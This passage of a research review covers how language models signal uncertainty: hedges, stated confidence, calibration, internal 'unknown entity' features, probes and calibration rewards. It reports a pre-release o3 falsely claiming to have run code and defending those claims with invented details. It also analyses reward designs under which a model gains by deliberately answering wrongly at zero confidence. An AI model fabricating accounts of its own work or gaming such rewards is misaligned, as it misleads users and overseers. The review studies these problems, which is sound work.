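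This suggests that later training can break the link between hedging and uncertainty, but the evidence comes from one base model. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of only 0.14, so there was little correlation to lose. Averages over whole datasets also can't show whether a model hedges the uncertain answers within a dataset, which is what the patient with ten medical answers needs.

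Calibrating a model's confidence to its accuracy did not reliably improve its wording. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities, raised cMFG in eight of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two other methods cut it to between 0.10 and 0.29. These scores are hard to interpret because the worst possible wording scores 0.25 when every confidence level counts equally. Scores below 0.25 must leave out some confidence levels or weight them unequally.

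### Whether models have a code of their own

A model might use hedges consistently but not as people do. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, a human reader would misjudge its confidence, but a developer could learn what the word meant for that model and translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models hedge consistently in this sense, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They asked each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They measured confidence by repeated sampling, then calculated the average confidence of the sentences containing each hedge. They also calculated an average for sentences with no hedge.

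Within a dataset, a model's average confidence was similar for different hedges. The standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For example, if the mean were 0.8 and the standard deviation 10% of that, most of the averages would fall between about 0.72 and 0.88, whether the word was "possibly" or "likely". Confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the averages were not close because the models were equally sure of everything.

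The meaning of a hedge also changed between tasks. For GPT-5, a hedge's average confidence on one dataset predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from that dataset with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for sentences from other datasets. Several models used the same hedge at higher confidence on datasets where they were more accurate, so a word such as "likely" partly reflected how easy the task was.

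The order of the hedges seemed more stable. A hedge that went with high confidence on one dataset usually did so on another, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Most of that correlation came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.39. In the two models whose results they plot by correctness, wrong answers also tended to carry hedges with lower average confidence than right answers did. So a reader can learn something from whether these models hedge, but little from which hedge they use.

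Prompting may raise faithfulness scores without making hedges more selective. *MetaFaith* describes prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own confidence. Liu and colleagues report that these improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that people preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedges 83% of the time. But when Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, the confidence levels behind different hedges moved closer together in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This would be consistent with models hedging more often without getting much better at distinguishing doubtful claims from reliable ones.

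### How training could produce empty hedges

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for adding a caveat wherever the example answers have one. If every medical answer in the examples ends with "please consult a doctor", the model lowers its loss by doing the same, even on questions it can answer reliably. This follows from the loss function, and Kang and colleagues' work on unfamiliar questions shows that models do copy the style of their example answers. The stock caveats of current chat models may come from such examples, but this is still conjecture because tracing them would require the private training data.

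Graders could also teach a model to hedge by rewarding caution. Raters slightly prefer plain statements on factual questions, but grading guides for medical or legal answers might reward warnings. A guide that gives credit for any caveat doesn't train the model to add caveats only where they are useful. Shi and colleagues' training on unanswerable problems showed that a reward can make a cautious phrase such as "I don't know" much more common, but it is still conjecture that real graders reward empty caveats.

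In RLVR, a caveat does not affect the reward if the checking program reads only the final answer. By definition, then, the reward does not directly train a model to hedge on wrong answers instead of right ones, or to drop hedges it learned earlier. Whether this explains the empty hedges in finished models is unknown. Tülu 3's results cannot show whether it does, because the link between wording and confidence was already near zero before RLVR began.

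An experiment could separate these causes by training copies of one model under three rules for caveats. The first would reward a caveat on any answer, the second would reward a caveat only on a wrong answer, and the third would ignore caveats. Researchers could then compare how often each copy hedged its right and wrong answers.

### Claims about checking, reasoning and mistakes

When a model comments on its own work, as in "I have double-checked this", a record of its output and tool use can show whether the comment is true. If the model had no means of running code, "I ran the code and it works" is false even if the code does work.

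In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, o3 said it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its reply. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with further invented details. Transluce suggested that rewards for correct final answers might encourage this behaviour. It also noted that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to answer questions about its past work without a record of it. Both explanations are hypotheses. The tests found the behaviour in the pre-release model but did not measure how often users of the released model would encounter it.

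Explanations of how a model reached an answer are harder to verify, because there may be no record to check them against. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared such explanations with the quality of the answers. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had handwritten replies to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee asked six models to match each reply to its author's age and gender and to state their confidence. Style was a misleading guide to age, because the 17-year-old's reply was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old's was mostly about ice hockey tickets. After most sessions, Lee revealed the correct labels and asked the model to explain how it had made its choices.

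| Model | Accuracy (chance is 33%) | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 | 2 of 114 |
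| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 | 68 of 114 |

The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions in which Lee said nothing about where the texts came from, and the other two columns pool several versions of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the model that hedges at random. Its average confidence was almost equal to its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular match was unrelated to whether that match was right. Claude Fable 5 was the only model that was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight.

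DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 and opened 108 by thanking the user, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. It may have mentioned stereotypes so often partly because it had more mistakes to explain, but GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and mentioned them only twice. How readily a model names a bias in its past answers is therefore a poor guide to how good those answers were. Lee counted a word stem and did not have people classify the explanations, so the figures don't show how many of the mentions were self-criticism.

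The task is too narrow to support general rates. Each model saw the same three texts repeatedly, so hundreds of ratings may reflect little more than which of the three it misread most easily. Lee also chose the texts because their style pointed to the wrong age, which makes confidence based on style look worse than it would on ordinary writing. Lee did not compare the models' guesses with human guesses, and describes the work as a case study of a mechanism, not an estimate of how often it occurs.

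A model can likewise apologise for an error without correcting it, writing "you're right, I apologise" and then rewording the same wrong answer. Lee's sessions ended with the explanation, so they can't show whether DeepSeek V4 would have done better on a second attempt. Lee proposes testing this by showing the model the texts again, in a new order, within the same conversation. Earlier research that Lee reviews found that models are often poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback. Readers have to compare the new answer with the old one to tell whether the model has corrected the error.

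Some comments by a model on its own answers do carry information. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary, describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI fine-tuned to confess when it had broken its instructions or made something up. The summary gives these results for five hallucination tests:

| | Admitted a hallucination | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

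The four figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not account for the rest. Based on these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in 21% of the cases without one. The chance of a hallucination was 78% after a confession and 6% without one. These confessions were more informative than the selective hedges in the worked example. However, according to the summary, a model won't confess to an error it doesn't detect. Hallucinations also occurred in over 40% of the test cases, and where they are rarer, false confessions would make up a larger share of all confessions.

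### What readers do with hedges and explanations

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.59. The models' token probabilities reached about 0.75 on the same questions, so they contained information about correctness that people did not get from the explanations.

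In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People gave the lowest estimates when the model wrote "not sure" and the highest when it wrote "sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The longest responses were typically between 64 and 115 words. The shortest were typically nine words and contained only the answer and the expression of certainty. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did.

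Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's token confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, for example where token confidence was low and the explanation began with "I am not sure". In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The estimate comes from existing data rather than a new experiment, but it suggests that informative hedges would help ordinary readers judge how far to trust an answer.

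Although people's judgement improved when the wording matched the model's confidence, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, so a hedge gave them reason to doubt the model but nothing better to rely on. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% had they kept the model's answer.

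Hedging may help people more when they can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the engine's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "there is uncertainty, but it seems".

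The first-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and people's own answers became more accurate. Based on an exploratory analysis, the researchers attribute the gain to people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though people still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

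Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so by the hedge-information test they carried no information about which answers were right. They still helped, probably because the system's accuracy was low. Suppose people who search for themselves find the right answer 70% of the time. If a hedge leads them to search instead of relying on a system that is right 50% of the time, their chance of being right rises by 20 percentage points, even if the hedge was random. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same hedge would lower it by 25 points. The result therefore supports hedging by an unreliable system whose users can search elsewhere, but does not show that frequent hedges would help users of an accurate one.

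People can also rely on a model's signs of uncertainty instead of checking its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a language model that showed its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more often. Marking it on relations, a more structured display, did not, but it made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. They therefore had less independent evidence for their decisions, which matters most when the uncertainty information is unreliable.

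### What developers ask for and what excessive hedging costs

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules against overconfidence and empty caution. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It wants models to express uncertainty when that could affect what the user does, and to avoid vague disclaimers that fit any answer. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also criticises needless warnings and caveats, and deliberately vague answers that avoid taking a position.

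Both documents set goals, and neither is evidence that the models meet them. OpenAI's ranking also doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, and those gaps determine how much hedging is too much. The table uses example values of 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.5 for a hedged right answer and −1 for a hedged wrong answer. It applies them to a model that gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, with two possible penalties for a confident wrong answer.

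| Hedging policy | Total if a confident error costs 1.5 | Total if a confident error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 250 | −200 |
| Hedge every answer | 50 | 50 |
| Hedge 400 answers at random | 170 | −100 |
| Hedge 400 answers selectively | 290 | 200 |

When confident errors are only moderately harmful, hedging every answer is the worst of the four policies, because it weakens 700 right answers to soften 300 wrong ones. When confident errors are very harmful, it is much better than not hedging, which may be why blanket caveats appeal to developers who worry about medical or legal harm. Selective hedging has the highest total in both columns, but it requires a model that can detect which of its answers are doubtful.

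## Whether a model that sounds sure still registers its own uncertainty

A model can hedge selectively only if something inside it differs between its doubtful answers and its reliable ones. Later training might erase that difference, or might leave it in place and only stop the model from expressing it. The second problem should be easier to fix, because the model would already have the information and would only need to learn to express it.

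### High confidence in the right order

A rise in token confidence does not prove that a model has lost information about its uncertainty. Suppose a base model gives its best answer 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. Training it to give its best answer every time will raise both figures, perhaps to 99.6% and 73%. Both are now too high, but confidence is still higher on the easy questions.

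Temperature rescaling can repair this kind of error. A model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher $T$ brings them closer together without changing which option is most likely. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the best calibration on a set of marked answers, then use it on new questions. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that this improved calibration across the question-answering models it tested. Chat assistants were not yet common at the time.

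The table shows two tuned models with identical confidence on two-option questions, half in each row. Only the first model's ranking survived tuning.

| Confidence after tuning | Confidence at $T = 2.5$ | Accuracy, ranking intact | Accuracy, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 73% | 60% | 60% | 75% |

Rescaling lowers the first model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to 0. No temperature lowers the second model's ECE below about 0.10, because its confidence still differs between two groups that are equally reliable. If tuning had instead given every question the same confidence, rescaling could bring the ECE to 0 without restoring the ranking.

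### Asking a model to mark its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by Anthropic researchers, is the usual starting point for this question, though it mostly concerns base models. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They used P(True) to mean the probability the model assigned to "A". For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

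Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included 20 examples, and on short answers it also improved when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts at the question. If the model was evaluating "James Monroe" as the third US president, for example, the prompt could show that it had also answered "Thomas Jefferson" in two of its attempts.

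A second measure, P(IK), is the model's estimate of the probability that "I know" the answer, made before it proposes one. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict how many would be right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. The same trivia-trained model scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on a passage-completion test.

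P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model knows. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that were pre-trained on different data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF. The model looked badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. If training had scrambled the model's ranking of answers by confidence, one setting would be unlikely to work on all three. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

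A newer model needed a much larger correction and benefited less from it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a task with images. Its token confidence averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right. Rescaling with a temperature of 16.5 lowered average confidence to 53% and cut ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, a difference that could be due to chance, so confidence was still a weak guide to which placements were wrong. The study did not test GPT-4.1's base model, so this weakness may have existed before tuning.

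### Ranking before and after tuning

Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning mostly show small changes in how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as in the GRPO experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two programming models on short Python tasks. After tuning, both were more certain of programs that failed. OpenCoder's ability to separate working programs from failing ones showed no systematic change. DeepSeek-Coder's improved, but its base version had an AUROC of 0.44, which means it tended to be more certain of failing programs than of working ones.

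A model can therefore be very overconfident and still rank its answers well. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested Microsoft-Decision-1 on medical questions and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33 and an AUROC, which measures ranking, of 0.81. Not all current models are overconfident. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were slightly too low on exam questions. A rule that sent answers below 90% confidence to a person held back 37 of its Spanish answers, only three of which were wrong.

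*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compares base and tuned models by finding the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The two directions were very similar, and the base model's could also be used to change the tuned model's behaviour. The direction for refusing requests differed between the two models. This fits the idea that later training changes what a model does with information about truth more than it changes the information, though telling true statements from false ones is not the same as detecting one's own errors.

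### Features for unfamiliar names

Researchers can test this more directly by finding an internal sign of doubt and changing it. For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active "features", many of which people can interpret.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this tool to Google's Gemma 2. They asked the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. Both showed this pattern in all four categories. The feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry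 Men".

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model (2 billion parameters) refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. When the researchers removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

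Since the features came from the base model, pre-training had already produced a sign of unfamiliarity, and chat tuning appears to have connected it to refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The changes were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally do.

The connection was also incomplete, because the model still leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. In a related chat model, Gemma 2B, they looked only at questions that the model had answered instead of refusing. They found another feature that, in ordinary text, responds to missing information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. When they read this feature before the answer began, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model had a sign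 of doubt on these questions but answered anyway.

### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the assistant role, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

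The researchers explain the difference in three steps. First, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. Second, a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Third, with the refusal suppressed, the features for Jordan and for sport produce "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by strengthening or suppressing features.

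| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually refuses |

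The third result did not fit the account, and the other changes had to be large to have an effect, so the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

The last row shows how the mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising the name was enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it was asked for. Claude did refuse when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

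Larger tests suggest models often answer despite an internal sign that they should not. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families on questions with no definite answer and on texts that lacked the information needed to answer. Before the first word of each reply, they subtracted the highest logit for a word that begins an abstention from the highest logit for any other word. A positive difference means the model is about to answer, and this measure predicted the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time.

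The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A badly placed cutoff could explain part of the problem, although requiring a larger difference before answering would block some good answers as well as some bad ones. But a small classifier using the components involved made 12.2 points more correct decisions than the model's own cutoff, with 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. The components therefore held information that was partly lost in the model's final scores.

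### Probes and what they detect

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, without changing the model. Probes often predict correctness better than the model's own stated confidence does. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence on over 90% of questions when simply asked for a percentage. On questions where this stated confidence was close to useless, probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

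Probes can also detect errors in answers that appear confident. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three open models on questions about financial reports. Probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for P(True). On one of the two question sets, they also did this better than output-based measures when the model was confident. The other set had too few confident errors for a clear comparison.

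Preference training can't be the only reason that models fail to report their internal uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no chat tuning. The direction in its hidden states that predicted accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that predicted its stated confidence, so a change in one hardly predicted a change in the other.

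Probe results should be read with care, partly because some tests are too easy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a popular test. But *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that HaluEval puts correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

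A probe may also reveal little that a reader couldn't get from the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on written-out reasoning beat a predictor that used only the text, but by less than the preset margin.

Probes also often fail on new kinds of question. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) attributes this to probes learning patterns specific to one task instead of a general sign of confidence. But *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes trained on standard benchmarks could compete with other methods on open-ended answers, though results varied by setting. Results were also uneven for Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), which was trained on trivia.

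A probe may detect how committed a model is to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), hidden states in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer predicted the model's confidence well but its correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. The model's calibrated token confidence predicted correctness about as well, at 0.62, so the hidden states provided no extra information about which answers were wrong.

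### Errors that look like recall

To explain these mixed results, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, since Obama's name often appears near Chicago in text. It would use the same association to answer correctly that he studied there.

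To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions and blocked the flow of information from the name in the question to the answer. When a model answered wrongly, they classed the error as associated with the name if blocking it changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
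|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC for telling them from correct answers | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Share the model refused after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |
| Share of all answers, least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of all answers, most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |

Most errors in this test were unassociated, and these are the best candidates for unexpressed doubt. The model had little to go on, its hidden states reflected this, and training could use that signal to teach it to refuse. Invented birthdays for obscure people are probably in this group, as are many answers to questions that lack essential details. Repeated sampling should expose many of these errors too, because nothing ties the model to one guess.

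Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but 29% of those about the most popular subjects, which people may well ask about more often. The exact shares depend on where the researchers drew the line between the two types. On associated errors, the detectors' performance ranged from little better than chance to only moderately good. Detectors may also struggle with widely repeated myths, since a model that has learned a myth from many texts can recall it as readily as a fact. The Karpathy answer falls between the two types because the name was familiar, but the "known answer" features were weaker than for a fact the model had learned.

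Later training can hide a model's uncertainty about errors that don't come from a strong false association, and better training can bring much of it back. When a strong false association does cause the error, the model may have little uncertainty to express. Rescaling its confidence or asking it to be more honest would not reveal such an error, so someone has to check the answer against an outside source.

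## Training methods that reward accurate statements of confidence

If a model has information about its uncertainty that its answers do not reflect, a different reward might train it to report that uncertainty. Several groups have tested this by changing what reinforcement learning or preference training rewards.

### A reward for being right, minus a Brier penalty

The simplest method comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who call it reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

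$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

An answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence.

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it should still give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, one with a 20% chance has 0.04, and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has zero. RLCR therefore teaches an unsure model to guess and state low confidence rather than abstain.

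The method needs the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 at 60%. The model could raise that to 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty has the same problem even when right answers earn a point. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.07, while nonsense at 0% confidence still gets 0.

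Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that some answers would be uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six tests of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense that were not used in training.

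| Stated confidence, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row matches the scores of a model that states 100% confidence every time, with an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC at chance. The base model was not much better. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 93%. On HotpotQA, training with the right-or-wrong reward then raised confidence by about 7 points and accuracy by 23, so ECE fell. On the other tests, confidence rose by about the same amount while accuracy barely changed. Damani and colleagues' statement that ordinary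 reinforcement learning "hurts calibration" is therefore true of the unfamiliar tests but not of the training task.

RLCR almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere to 0.21, which the researchers acknowledge is still large. They also added up the model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA, as they should be when only one answer can be right, but were often higher on unfamiliar tests.

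Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward, though its prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, may explain part of it. When the researchers gave the same prompt to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09.

A separate classifier can do nearly as well as RLCR on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the classifier and RLCR both had an ECE of 0.10, and the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR needs only one model, though, and its confidence generalised better to unfamiliar tests. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward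 gave useless statements of confidence, but its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Ordinary reinforcement learning had therefore not removed the model's information about which answers were likely to be right.

### Rewards that invite deliberate mistakes

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a reward that gives $f(c)$ for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. The expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right, as under a proper scoring rule, and a model must never earn more by choosing a worse answer. A proper scoring rule meets the second condition exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one near zero confidence.

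RLCR satisfies the rule that a right answer must not earn less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. At 0% confidence, both earn 0. Doubling the Brier penalty would break this rule, because the right answer would then earn −1 while the wrong one still earned 0. If the model honestly reported its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward would be $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 50%. On such questions, the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

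Tan and colleagues also show that safe rewards are closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Imagine an exam that draws a threshold $t$ at random. If the model's stated confidence $c$ is below $t$, the examiner counts the response as an abstention. Otherwise a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$. If low thresholds are more common than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$, the average payments are

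$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

These are exactly the rewards RLCR uses. If all thresholds are instead equally likely, a right answer receives $c$ and a wrong one receives $c + \ln(1-c)$. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward can be written this way, with some choice of weights and constants.

The choice of weights determines which errors are penalised more. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, RLCR's penalty is 0.04 whether the model states 50% or 90%. With equally likely thresholds, the penalty is 0.130 for stating 90% and 0.047 for stating 50%, so a model that can't state the exact probability does better to understate it. Tan and colleagues arranged eight rewards in order, from the right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't penalise overconfidence, to the one with equally likely thresholds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four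 datasets, Qwen3-4B on two and Gemma 4 E2B on one. For the Qwen models, they used a variant of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had identified as a cause of overconfidence.

The models generally became less overconfident across the order. RLCR and the reward with equally likely thresholds both produced well-calibrated confidence on one mathematics set, so a reward that favours caution does not always make a model underconfident. Qwen3-4B did not follow the pattern on DeepMath, a harder mathematics set, which Tan and colleagues attribute to replies in an invalid format.

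The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy under each of six rewards, three of which are safe. The first two columns come from a version of HotpotQA with two documents removed at random.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Equally likely thresholds | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |
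| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

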